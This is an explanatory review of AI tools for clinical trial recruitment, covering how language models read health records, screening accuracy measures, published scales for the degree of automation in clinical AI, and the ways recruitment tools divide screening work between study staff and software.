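# Human Oversight and the Degree of Automation in Clinical AI: Trial Recruitment Tools and the Division of Work Between Clinicians and Models

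## What do AI recruitment tools do, and where do people come in?

Clinical trial recruitment means finding patients who qualify for a medical study, asking whether they want to take part, and enrolling those who agree and pass the final tests. AI recruitment tools take over parts of that work, mainly reading medical records. Some only point staff to the relevant passage in a record. Others rule out most patients before a person reviews their records, or contact patients directly.

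Finding patients is a bigger obstacle to trial recruitment than persuading them to join. Fewer than 8% of eligible cancer patients enrol in a trial, yet 55% to 80% of those whom staff identify and invite agree to take part, according to figures that Kern (2026) collects in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a review from January 2026, estimates that slow recruitment ends 20% to 40% of oncology trials early.

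### One patient's way into a trial

Anna is an invented patient, a 61-year-old with type 2 diabetes who might join an invented trial of a new diabetes drug. The trial's protocol, which sets out how the study will run, contains inclusion criteria, all of which she must meet, and exclusion criteria, any one of which rules her out. The criteria used here come from a list in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026). Anna must speak English, make her own medical decisions and have an HbA1c value (a blood measure of average sugar levels over recent months) between 6.5% and 9.5%. She would be excluded if she had had a heart attack in the past six months or taken any dietary supplement other than vitamin D in the past two months.

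Trial designers write these criteria in ordinary prose. Software can separate them and turn them into database queries, but *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a 2026 review, lists invented content and wrong mappings among the typical failures of that conversion.

The next step is prescreening, a first check of existing records against the main criteria before anyone contacts the patient. Usually a research coordinator, the staff member who runs the trial day to day, does this by hand and takes doubtful cases to a clinician. A simple query can find Anna's HbA1c of 7.8% in a laboratory table. Her heart attack is harder to check. It happened eight months ago, which is long enough ago for the trial, but a clinic note from last month still says "recent heart attack" because a doctor copied the phrase from an older note. A hurried coordinator or a program could rule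 her out because of that phrase. Anna would then be a missed patient (a false negative), an eligible person whom screening wrongly leaves out.

Software can do much of this step, either by searching for patients who fit a trial or by searching for trials that fit a patient. Rosenthal (2025) describes MSK-MATCH, a system from the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre. In past records from six breast cancer trials, it settled 61.9% of cases on its own and passed the rest to people. Kern's TrialTriage emails the investigator when a fact is missing and reclassifies the patient after the reply, but Kern has tested it only on synthetic patients. Kern also cites evidence that when processing was delayed by 48 hours after a scan showed a cancer progressing, 20% of patients started another treatment before the trial notification arrived.

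If Anna gets through prescreening, the coordinator checks her full record against every criterion and may find the discharge letter that dates her heart attack. A tool can help by showing the relevant passages beside each criterion. The investigator, the clinician legally responsible for the trial at that site, then judges what the criteria leave open, such as whether Anna is well enough to manage the extra visits. In Targeted Oncology's *Human Oversight in the Era of AI-Enabled Trial Matching* (2026), Shaalan Beg of ConcertAI, which sells matching software, discusses an arrangement in which programs gather records and rank candidates while clinicians make the final decisions on eligibility and consent.

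Next, Anna's own doctor or the coordinator usually tells her about the trial, though a program could send the message. A conversation also brings out facts that aren't in her records. Anna mentions that she takes vitamin D and nothing else. Staff explain the study and its risks, and she signs a consent form. Formal screening begins only after she has signed, with a physical examination, fresh blood tests and any scans needed to decide whether she may enter. Software can help to interpret laboratory results and digital pathology slides, but people still have to examine her and draw the blood. Kern reports that about a quarter of the patients who reach this stage in early-phase cancer trials do not qualify. If Anna passes, the investigator enrols her.

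### How a language model reads a record

An electronic health record is a hospital's digital file on a patient. Part of it is structured, with age, laboratory values and diagnosis codes in fixed fields. The rest is free text, such as letters, progress notes and summaries of phone calls. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance*, Unlu, Shin and colleagues (2024) counted how many eligibility criteria the fixed fields could settle in a heart failure trial at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. They settled five of the six inclusion criteria but only five of the 17 exclusion criteria. For the other 13, someone had to read the notes, and the average patient had 120 of them from the past two years. Rosenthal's breast cancer patients averaged about as many, with 88,518 documents for 731 people.

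Older programs searched these notes for fixed words and phrases. A large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can answer a question about a passage even when the wording is new to it. In the simplest setup, the model receives the record and one criterion and answers "met" or "not met".

Sending 120 notes for every question is slow and expensive, and some patients' notes exceeded what GPT-4 could process at once. Unlu and colleagues therefore built RECTIFIER, which finds relevant passages before asking GPT-4 the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The program splits the notes into overlapping chunks of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A second model converts each chunk and the question into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. The program then sends GPT-4 only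 the three chunks closest to the question, and GPT-4 answers yes or no. Thirteen questions cost about ten cents per patient.

The saving introduces a new source of error, because the model cannot use a passage that the search did not fetch. When the team tried smaller chunks, the system overlooked a valve replacement in one case and the end of a drug treatment in another. In Anna's case, if the search fetches last month's mention of a "recent heart attack" but not the discharge letter, the model will give a wrong answer even if it interprets the fetched text correctly.

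Better retrieval does not help if the notes are wrong, and coordinators work from the same notes. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) cites a survey of more than 22,000 patients in which 21% reported errors in their notes, and an analysis of outpatient notes that found 70% of the text came from templates or earlier notes.

The separate answers then have to become one verdict. Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment*, formalise the rule, which for an eligible patient comes to

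$$\text{eligible} \iff \forall c \in C_{inc}: M'(c,P)\ \text{ and }\ \forall c \in C_{exc}: \neg M'(c,P)$$

where $P$ is the patient's data, $C_{inc}$ and $C_{exc}$ are the two sets of criteria, and $M'(c,P)$ is true when the patient fits criterion $c$. One wrong answer is enough to lose an eligible patient. A screener who gets each of 13 questions right 99% of the time, with independent errors, keeps only about 88% of eligible patients ($0.99^{13}$). The heart failure study shows a similar drop: GPT-4 was right on 97.9% to 100% of patients depending on the question, but on 92.7% for overall eligibility. The study staff went from 91.7% to 100% on single questions to 89.1% overall.

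### Measuring a screener

Accuracy of that kind doesn't show how many eligible patients the screener found, which is what trial staff most want to know. For example, in *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification*, Krückel, Fasching and colleagues (2025) took 124 cases from the breast tumour board at the University Hospital Erlangen, a meeting where specialists discuss treatment. They wrote six fictitious trial protocols with five criteria each. Two specialists, two junior doctors and ChatGPT-4.0 judged every case, and two other physicians set the reference answers. One junior doctor's results for protocol A were as follows.

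| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor said eligible | 2 (true positives) | 7 (false positives) | 9 |
| Doctor said not eligible | 0 (missed patients) | 115 (true negatives) | 115 |
| Total | 2 | 122 | 124 |

Sensitivity is the share of eligible patients whom the screener finds, here 2 of 2, or 100%. Specificity is the share of ineligible patients whom the screener correctly rules out, here 115 of 122, or 94.3%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are eligible, here 2 of 9, or 22%. It is low despite the high specificity because eligible patients are rare, so even a small error rate among the 122 ineligible patients produces seven false flags, compared with two correct ones. A coordinator who works through the flagged patients soon learns roughly what the positive predictive value is, but sensitivity is much harder to judge because the missed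 patients are not on the list.

The other junior doctor missed both eligible patients and wrongly flagged one, but still got 121 of 124 answers right. The colleague who found both eligible patients got only 117 right. Two eligible patients are also too few to measure sensitivity precisely, so the 95% confidence interval for that colleague's 100% sensitivity runs from 15.8% to 100%.

### How French cancer centres screen

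La Rosa, Vaterkowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Truth Is, We Must Miss Some*, asked people in French cancer research how screening works in practice. In 2023 they interviewed 25 of the 31 people they approached, for 30 to 90 minutes each. Ten were oncologists who lead trials, and five were clinical research assistants, who do much of the work described here as the research coordinator's. The rest included data scientists, industry representatives and developers of matching tools or registries. The sample included no patients, and it probably leaves out doctors who seldom think of trials, because everyone interviewed had spent more than five years in cancer research.

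The interviewees described two stages of screening. Prescreening uses a short list of facts, such as general fitness, other serious illnesses, the stage of the cancer and earlier treatment. A research assistant, with the investigator's help, then checks the full record against all the criteria, which one oncologist put at about 60 per trial. The process involves the patient, the treating clinician, the investigator, the research assistant, the data scientist and the medical coding expert. Much of the communication between them depends on knowing each other personally. Some participants estimated that up to 70% of trial patients come from other centres, although a hospital that refers a patient elsewhere loses the income.

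The weak point in recruitment is clinicians' memory. Treating clinicians are the only professionals who bridge routine care and research, and they have to remember which trials are open while they see patients. One oncologist's remark gave the paper its title: "The truth is, we must miss some. Our memory is not extensible." Nothing in the interviews suggests that anyone had settled on an acceptable number of missed patients. Staff tolerate the losses because they lack time and get no reward for this work, and some think the present system does well enough. Oncologists were more satisfied with it than research assistants. One assistant, who rechecks the lists from treatment meetings for overlooked patients, reported finding "a lot", more than half for some studies, and added that clinicians had come to rely on these checks.

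Human discretion can also have the opposite effect. General fitness is judged partly on impression, and some clinicians put forward patients they expect to fail because they do not want to refuse someone on a feeling.

The interviewees agreed that software may do the prescreening and that a person should do the final review. Most wanted an alert inside the programs they already use, during the consultation or the treatment meeting. The three tool developers in the study had instead built separate programs that require doctors to enter the data. A statistician warned that people would stop looking at the alerts after too many false alarms, which is a risk when a tool has low positive predictive value. Interviewees had mixed views on giving patients direct access, since using a tool without a doctor could raise false hopes.

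This division of work protects Anna less than it seems to. The final review covers only patients who pass prescreening, so if the software screens her out, the coordinator never opens her record.

### The human yardstick

Doctors also miss eligible patients. On another of the Erlangen protocols, C, five of the 124 patients were eligible, and each of the four doctors found between one and three of them, even though they had a tidy summary of each case and only five criteria to apply. ChatGPT-4.0, a model now well out of date, found two of the five and wrongly flagged 20 other patients, while none of the doctors wrongly flagged anyone on that protocol. Across all six protocols, the doctors between them found 18 of the 19 eligible patients, so human performance depends heavily on how many doctors review the cases.

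In Boston, RECTIFIER screened patients more accurately than study staff without clinical licences. Measured against an expert clinician, the staff reached a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 83.6% for overall eligibility, while RECTIFIER reached 92.3% and 93.9%. The staff were doing the routine screening for a real trial, so their results reflect current practice better than those of doctors taking part in a test.

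Manual reading is also slow. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, Claessens, Simon and colleagues (2026) recorded that oncologists spent 44.7 hours on 341 patient-trial pairs, or about eight minutes each, reading only meeting reports. Whole charts can take longer. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, a 2025 study of chart review for eye research rather than trial recruitment, measured 25.2 minutes per chart and an accuracy of 82%.

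Even the reference answers are human judgements. The two oncologists independently screened each pancreatic cancer case, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and a third settled their differences. Unlu and colleagues describe an older woman with obesity, breathlessness and swollen legs, whose doctor had written that she did not have heart failure because one blood test was normal. The study staff followed the note, but RECTIFIER classified her as having heart failure. The researchers agreed with RECTIFIER, reasoning that this blood test alone cannot rule out the disease in patients with obesity.

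## How can the degree of automation be described?

Clinical software is usually labeled "assistive" or "autonomous", but a recruitment tool that can rule out a patient before the coordinator opens their record fits neither label well. Researchers and professional bodies have devised finer scales. Some rank software by the steps it performs or the kind of output it produces, others by who makes the final decision or whether someone can intervene before the output takes effect. The same program can therefore rank low on one scale and high on another.

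### Steps of the work

The most influential scheme comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so the model describes a system with four levels, while older scales used a single number. They intended the model to help designers choose these levels by their effects on the people involved, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

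In Anna's case, fetching the discharge letter is acquisition, and working out from it that her heart attack happened eight months ago is analysis. Concluding that that exclusion criterion does not rule her out is decision selection, and adding her name to the coordinator's list is action.

In *AI technologies and their application in health care settings*, Magrabi (2022) presented her team's classification of 49 machine-learning medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by February 2020. The team classified each device by the latest of the four stages it automated. Four devices fell under acquisition (they sharpened scans but collected no data themselves), 14 under analysis, 29 under decision selection and two under action. For example, software that measures the intervals in a heart tracing belongs under analysis, while software that reports an irregular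 rhythm belongs under decision selection.

The team then sorted the same devices by autonomy, based on whether the user can verify the output and can rely or act on it. With the 23 "assistive" devices, the clinician must confirm or approve the output. Twelve supply "autonomous information", such as a measurement of lung volume, which the clinician can use as is when making a decision. The other 14 make an "autonomous decision" on their task, which staff can act on directly.

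Although 29 devices select a decision, only 14 count as deciding autonomously, so clinicians are not supposed to treat the decisions of at least 15 devices as final. The difference often lies in the instructions. For instance, the maker of one heart-rhythm program tells clinicians not to use its output as the primary interpretation. Because the team worked from FDA documents, its counts show how manufacturers intended clinicians to use the devices, which may not be how clinicians use them. European device law has the same weakness, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), because it uses the stated purpose to separate software that informs a decision from software that drives one, although the software's real influence depends on how people behave.

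A follow-up, *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025), sorted 104 later devices into the same three classes.

| | Cleared by February 2020 | May 2021 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 49 | 104 |
| Assistive | 47% | 52% |
| Autonomous information | 24% | 27% |
| Autonomous decision | 29% | 21% |

About nine in ten of these devices read medical images, so the figures describe radiology much better than they describe recruitment.

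### Who decides, and who stands by

A second family of scales is based on those used for self-driving cars. Harvard Medical School's *Defining autonomy in medical AI* proposes a risk-based model with graded levels to replace the split between assistive and autonomous. The level depends on who watches for medical events and responds to them, whether a backup decision-maker is available, and how narrowly the developers have defined the medical field, health system and patients. At level 3, the software acts and a clinician serves as backup. At level 5, it would work alone in any medical setting. The Harvard group thought this was unlikely to happen safely in the near term because each new field and population needs its own clinical evaluation.

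Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, describe a similar scale, using drug-dosing software as the example. Level 0 is ordinary care without AI. At level 1, clinicians can see a recommendation and are free to ignore it. At level 2, the software changes the dose while a doctor continually checks. At level 3, nobody watches all the time, so the software must detect when it is uncertain and call for help. Level 4 has no human backup. Festor and colleagues assign the final decision to the human up to level 2 and to the AI from level 3.

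They add that a level means something only in relation to a particular task and setting. For example, some stroke software detects a suspected stroke on a brain scan and alerts a doctor. Festor and colleagues put these programs at level 1 because doctors still diagnose and treat the patient. Magrabi's team classed triage alerts of this kind as autonomous decisions because the software selects by itself which scans to flag for urgent reading. Both classifications are correct for the task each team considered.

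### The kind of output

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body of US doctors, maintains the codes doctors use to report their services for payment. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* classifies AI by the software's output and the role that output plays in care. The AMA's editorial panel revised the text in May 2026.

| Class | What the software produces | The doctor's part |
|---|---|---|
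| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, without a derived score or category and without a conclusion | Interprets the data and reports |
| Augmentative | A new score, index or category that goes beyond adding, averaging or measuring | Uses it as one element of a wider judgement |
| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects it |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommended action that is about to go ahead | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first, for instance after an alert |
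| Autonomous, Level III | An action that starts automatically and continues unless someone intervenes | Oversees and reviews performance, typically over several interventions |

"Autonomous" has a broader meaning here than in everyday use. It applies to software that interprets data independently, even if a doctor has to approve every recommendation, as at Level I. Magrabi's team would call such software assistive.

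The boundary between the two lower classes has caused the most trouble. In AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), assistive software detected relevant data without analysing it, and augmentative software analysed or quantified it. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* explains that applicants and reviewers wanted a clearer line. The new wording distinguishes the two classes by whether the software derives a score or category. The panel has now accepted 43 codes that use the classes, up from one in 2021. All of them concern outputs that help to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A verdict on trial eligibility does none of these directly, so the classes apply to recruitment tools only by analogy.

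### The chance to step in

The shortest scale has three positions, which the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) diagram *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* orders from most to least oversight. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person reviews the individual case. AMIA warns that a human "check" is not enough.

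Real arrangements can fall between these positions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses AI agents, programs that carry out chains of actions too long for anyone to approve every step. Besides approval and monitoring, it lists batch review and oversight assisted by other AI systems. It recommends choosing among these methods based on an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility.

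A coordinator who looks through the week's exclusions every Friday is doing a batch review. She can restore a patient whom the software wrongly ruled out, but she doesn't approve each exclusion beforehand or watch the software as it runs. Whether a weekly review is soon enough depends on the disease. A week's delay probably makes no difference in Anna's diabetes trial, but it could be too long for a patient whose cancer is progressing, as in the evidence Kern cites.

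### Autonomy for some cases only

All these scales can be read as giving a system a single position. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, instead propose letting software act alone on a defined class of cases and keeping people in charge of the rest. Written delegation criteria assign each case to one of three paths: the AI's prediction is the final decision, a clinician decides without any AI prediction, or a clinician sees the prediction and then decides.

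They consider confidence alone a poor basis for the rules because neural networks are often confidently wrong and some decisions matter more than others. They therefore also base the rules on the type of task, the patient's clinical context, the importance of the decision, and the known weaknesses of both the software and the clinicians. The rules still use the confidence score, but developers have to calibrate it first so that predictions with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time.

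Their worked case is COBIx, a program that classifies tissue samples from the large bowel as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. Some 30% to 40% of these samples are normal, and overstretched pathologists have to report them all. Under the proposed rules, a sample would go through these checks:

1. If the slide is blurred, folded or contains the wrong tissue, a pathologist takes it.
2. If the patient has had a transplant, a pathologist takes it, because COBIx has no training in a rare complication that such patients can develop.
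3. If COBIx is unsure, a pathologist reads the slide and may ask for the prediction.
4. If COBIx is confident that the sample is abnormal, a pathologist reads it with the prediction in view.
5. If COBIx is confident that the sample is normal but the doctor who examined the bowel with a camera saw something abnormal, a pathologist reads it.
6. If COBIx is confident that the sample is normal and the camera examination was normal too, the software could issue the report alone.

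The last two rules matter most. They let COBIx act alone only when its finding is "normal" and a second, separate source of information agrees. COBIx can still miss a disease in these cases, but the camera examination makes that less likely.

Jia and colleagues propose a workflow but report no results from running it. Two of them co-founded Histofy, a company in this field, and a third does occasional work for it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the cases software can take over are the ones pathologists finish fastest, so removing 30% of the cases removes much less than 30% of the work. They add that automation would take away simple cases that trainees learn on, and that a pathologist who seldom sees a normal sample may lose the sense of what normal looks like and start to find disease where there is none.

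They also write that regulators have approved no device for autonomous use. This is hard to reconcile with Magrabi's 14 devices, one of which screens for diabetic eye disease in place of a human expert.

In recruitment, the nearest equivalent of a normal bowel sample is a patient who plainly does not qualify. For Anna's trial, the software might act alone on a patient whose latest HbA1c is 5.2% and whose record contains no diagnosis of diabetes, because these two separate pieces of evidence both suggest that the patient does not have diabetes. A person would review Anna's own case, because two of her documents conflict.

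### One tool on every scale

Suppose a less carefully designed tool reads the records of 1,000 patients at Anna's clinic. It hides 940 as ineligible and lists the other 60 for the coordinator, with the relevant passages beside each criterion. The coordinator checks those 60 and decides whom to take forward, but nobody looks at the 940. The example is invented, but the design is common-sense, and the vendor could describe it as decision support that leaves the choice of patients to study staff.

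| Scale | The 60 listed patients | The 940 hidden patients |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages (Parasuraman and colleagues) | Software acquires and analyses; the coordinator decides and acts | Software performs all four stages |
| Device classes (Magrabi) | Assistive | Autonomous decision |
| Graded autonomy (Harvard Medical School) | Assistive | Autonomous, without a backup decision-maker |
| Levels 0 to 4 (Festor and colleagues) | Level 1 | Level 4 |
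| Output classes (AMA) | Augmentative | Closest to autonomous Level III |
| Human and loop (AMIA) | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| Delegated autonomy (Jia and colleagues) | Clinician and AI together | AI only |

For the patients it lists, the tool is assistive in the ordinary sense. The AMA's revised wording puts it one class higher because a place on the list is already a category that the software has derived, though a person still interprets it. For the patients it hides, the tool is autonomous on every scale. It goes beyond the AMA's highest level, because Level III requires doctors to oversee the software and review its performance, and nobody at this clinic does either.

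Festor and colleagues considered level 4 unrealistic for drug dosing in 2021 and doubted that anyone should want it in healthcare. Yet even a simple filter on a patient list reaches level 4. The stakes are lower than in dosing, because a patient hidden by the filter continues with her usual treatment and loses only the chance to join a trial. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* accordingly treats a tool's impact on the trial as a second axis alongside its autonomy.

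Small design changes can alter how the tool is classified for the hidden patients without changing its classification for the listed ones. If the tool passes doubtful cases to the coordinator and hides only those it excludes with high confidence, it fits level 3 better for the patients it passes on. If it hides only patients whom laboratory values and diagnosis codes both rule out, it has delegated autonomy over a defined class of patients. A "show all" button would put the coordinator on the loop, at least formally. If she never presses it, the 940 patients are no better off than before, and a classification based on the intended use would not reflect that.

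The degree of automation therefore varies by step and by class of patient, and a single label for the product hides most of that variation. In this example, the label "assistive" is accurate for 6% of the patients. Two recent reviews of robotics reach a similar position. *The robotic PIANO* (2026), on surgery, argues that any description of automation must name the function as well as the level. For each automated function, it calls for a statement of the conditions under which the function works, the handover plan, the known ways it fails, the right to override it and who is accountable for it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who sets the goals and can override the system.

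Described in this way, the invented tool searches and reads all 1,000 records by itself, proposes 60 patients and waits for the coordinator, and excludes the other 940 with no review. A hospital choosing software learns far more from this description than from "level 1" or "level 4".

### The objection to ladders

A further drawback of numbered levels, according to critics of the driving scale, is that numbers running from "no automation" to "full automation" make more automation look like progress and the top level like the goal. The numbers also make it look as if each step up takes over a little more human work, when automation often changes the work instead. In driving, for example, engineers found that level 3, where the car drives and a person must take over on request, may be harder to get right than level 4, where no one has to take over.

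Medicine has adopted both the numbered levels used for driving automation and their progression toward autonomy. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) cites the driving levels as a model for its own three: an assistant that drafts reports for a doctor to confirm, a system that plans and carries out subtasks under review, and a system that handles a case from scan to follow-up appointment with minimal oversight. Its subtitle describes scaling medical agents "from assistance to autonomy". Dentistry has its own six levels in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026), although it at least ties each level to a defined clinical domain.

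Defenders of levels can point to the driving standard, which states that the numbers are names and imply no order of merit, sophistication or deployment, though few readers of a scale from 0 to 5 will take them that way. The standard also assigns a level to each feature of a car, so one car can have several levels.

A better description separates what a system can do from what an organisation allows it to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines five levels of allowed autonomy by the responsibility an organisation is willing to accept, and describes the human role at each as "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". A hospital could own software capable of the fourth level but restrict it to the second, where the software only makes recommendations and people carry them out. The hospital chooses the level and can change it. *From Black-Box Confidence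 to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it dangerous in healthcare to treat autonomy as the natural next step for a model that performs well, and proposes extending a system's authority only as evidence of its reliability accumulates.

That answer keeps the ordered levels of automation and adds a safeguard at each one. It is sound advice for a site that wants to automate more, but it still implies that sites should move toward the highest level. Delegated autonomy answers the objection more fully, because each class of cases can stay permanently at its own level. A trial site might let software exclude patients on laboratory values and leave every judgement about an old heart attack to the coordinator, with no plan to change either. The FDA figures also show no general move toward higher levels. The share of devices that decide autonomously fell from 29% to 21% between the two samples,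 though the later sample ends in April 2023 and predates most medical uses of large language models.

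## How do recruitment tools divide the work between people and models?

Recruitment tools share out the work in at least six ways, listed here roughly from most human work to least.

| Arrangement | What staff do | What staff normally never see |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the search | Edit the software's reading of the criteria, then check the patients it finds | Patients whom the query leaves out |
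| Assisted reading | Judge every chart, with the relevant passages marked | Unmarked passages, if staff read only the marked ones |
| Ranked trials | Choose from a list of trials for one patient | Trials that the model rejected or never retrieved |
| Filtering | Check the patients who pass | Patients who fail |
| Deferral | Decide the cases that the software cannot settle | Cases that the software settles by itself |
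| Direct questioning | Take over after the software has questioned the patient | Patients whom the software turns away |

More human work does not always mean more oversight of exclusions. A coordinator may spend an hour correcting a database query and still not see the patients it leaves out, just as she would not see those a language model rejects. Assisted reading is the only approach in which a person opens every chart.

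### Correcting the search before it runs

Criteria2Query 2.0, developed mainly at Columbia University, turns a trial's written criteria into a database query and lets staff correct its work on the way. Fang, Idnay and colleagues (2022), in *Combining human and machine intelligence for clinical trial eligibility querying*, describe the process:

1. The software receives the criteria as free text. It needs no patient data at this point.
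2. It picks out the medical terms, matches each to a standard concept, works out which terms a word such as "not" or "other than" applies to, and converts time limits and values into numbers.
3. The coordinator sees the result on an editable page, where she can add, delete or replace concepts and drop whole criteria.
4. The software writes the query, runs it on structured records, and lists the ID, age, gender and race of each patient it finds.
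5. The coordinator can change the criteria and run the query again.

Two of Anna's exclusion criteria show what can go wrong in the second step. If the software turned "in the past six months" into "ever", the query would exclude her for a heart attack that happened eight months ago. If it misjudged what "other than" covers, the query would exclude her for taking vitamin D. In criteria from COVID-19 trials, the software correctly judged the reach of such words for 92.4% of terms. Even a missing full stop could cause an error. In the phrase "autoimmune disease except prior thyroiditis", the software failed to connect "except" with "thyroiditis" until the team added one. It converted 91.6% of time expressions correctly, although the team had first set aside 426 of the 1,427, including those that were unclear or too complicated in structure.

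Unlike a misread chart, which affects one patient, a misread criterion affects everyone it applies to. That is a good reason to involve a person in interpreting the criteria, since one correction can prevent errors for many patients.

Ten research coordinators each tried the software on two of five Alzheimer's trials. They made 9.9 changes per trial on average, and more than half were deletions. Many of the deleted terms were too vague to search for, such as "multimorbidity". Other changes corrected obvious mistakes, such as the software reducing "mood stabilizer", a type of drug, to "mood". Deleting a whole criterion can only lengthen the list of patients, so some of this editing leaves the criterion to be checked by whoever reads the charts later.

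Experienced coordinators made more changes than novices. On one trial, all four coordinators had less than six months' experience of Alzheimer's research, and they averaged only six changes. Coordinators also disagreed. One criterion excluded people who should not take the drug acitretin, and gave osteoporosis and low blood albumin as examples. Some coordinators removed these examples from the query and others kept them, so the same protocol could produce different lists of patients depending on who edited the query.

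The coordinators liked being able to edit the software's interpretation of the criteria, but their satisfaction with that interpretation rose only from 4.00 to 4.10 out of 5 after they edited it. Fang and colleagues did not measure whether the edited queries found the right patients. Editing is optional, so if the coordinator changes nothing, the software runs the query using its original interpretation.

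### Reading every chart with help

In assisted reading, the model receives one patient's record and the trial's eligibility criteria. It returns the passages relevant to each criterion, often with a suggested answer. The coordinator can reject that answer and check the full record. The coordinator makes the final decision, so the model cannot exclude anyone by itself. One randomised trial tested this arrangement by giving research staff a language model to help them review the charts of patients with lung or bowel cancer.

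Recruitment tools differ in how much staff time they require. In *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues, 2025), staff reviewed the cases that MSK-MATCH could not settle. The software filled in the eligibility form beforehand and explained each answer by citing the source text. Screening time fell from 20 minutes to 43 seconds per case.

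Nobody can read 120 documents, about the average for these patients, in 43 seconds. In that time, a reviewer is checking the model's explanation against the text it cites, not judging the whole chart. That may be enough when the cited text answers the question, but it doesn't help when the explanation omits the decisive document. If the model cited last month's mention of a "recent heart attack" but not the discharge letter, Anna's coordinator would find the quotation accurate and agree with the model.

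Morrison, Sushil and Young (2025) write in *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* that citations make mistakes easier for users to correct. This is true when the model misreads a sentence it cites, but to find a passage the model overlooked, the coordinator has to search the record herself, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

### Choosing among ranked trials

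Other tools start from a patient and look for trials. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the University of Kentucky. It uses the university's own computers to run DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The model first reduces the patient's record to 14 kinds of information, such as diagnosis, earlier treatment and laboratory values. The software then searches ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of trials, using the exact diagnosis and then broader terms. It retrieved an average of 950 trials per patient for 30 synthetic patients. Leach and colleagues made the search broad so that it would miss fewer relevant trials. They could accept many irrelevant ones at this stage because software does the first sorting.

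The model then compares the patient with each trial and gives one of four labels: eligible now, possibly eligible in future, not eligible, or more information needed. It also gives its reasoning, how certain it is, and any tests that might settle the question. Eligibility changes with time, so the "future" label is more useful than a plain "no". For example, someone whose heart attack was five months ago does not qualify for Anna's trial today but might next month.

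An expert reads the results and can follow the reasoning, reject a match or ask for a missing fact. Leach and colleagues want her to verify the confident matches and resolve the ambiguous ones rather than check all 950 assessments, so she would not normally review the trials labelled "not eligible". The 14-part summary deserves particular attention because the model uses it for every trial. If it wrongly put Anna's heart attack in the past month, Anna could lose every trial that excludes patients with a recent heart attack. The Kentucky team has so far tested the system only on synthetic records.

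*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) reports that clinicians at a working tumour board chose among suggestions from TrialGPT 2.0 for six months. These suggestions take into account the patient's current clinical needs and local priorities, so they already include some judgements that clinicians would otherwise make.

In both systems, the output has no effect until someone acts on it. If no clinician looks at the list, the patient continues with ordinary care and doesn't hear about the trials.

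### Checking only the patients who pass

A filter applies one trial's criteria to many patients. *Translating evidence into practice* (Syed, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at UT Health San Antonio by adapting the original TrialGPT, which suggested trials for a single patient. The model uses progress notes to score each of a patient's visits separately, and the software combines the results into one score per patient. A score below 0 means the patient is ineligible, a score of 2 or more counts as a match, and a score near 3 means a strong match.

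Study staff review the resulting list and can remove anyone from it, but they cannot add a patient they have never seen. RECTIFIER divides the work the same way when staff review only the patients it passes.

The San Antonio team compared the scores with expert judgements on 149 patients, 11 of whom were eligible for the trial. The filter selected 12 patients, nine of whom were eligible. It missed the other two eligible patients, who scored about 1.7, just below the cut-off. The team also studied 55 patients with scores between 1 and 3, who included all 11 eligible patients. A cut-off of 1 would have missed nobody, but staff would have had to read at least 55 charts instead of 12. The team reports that manual review takes 20 minutes per chart, so finding the last two patients would have taken more than 14 extra hours.

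Two more patients may well be worth two days' work for a trial that struggles to find 11 eligible people, but they may not be for a large trial of a common disease. A person still makes this choice, but only once, by setting the cut-off that applies to every patient. The coordinator who works through the list may not know the cut-off, or that two people fell just short of it.

One way to miss fewer patients is to relax the software's criteria and rely on experts to remove the unsuitable ones. Liu, Gong and colleagues did this in *Improving Identification and Enrollment in HR+/HER2− Breast Cancer Trials Using AI*. They identified more patients, but consent and enrolment did not rise in proportion.

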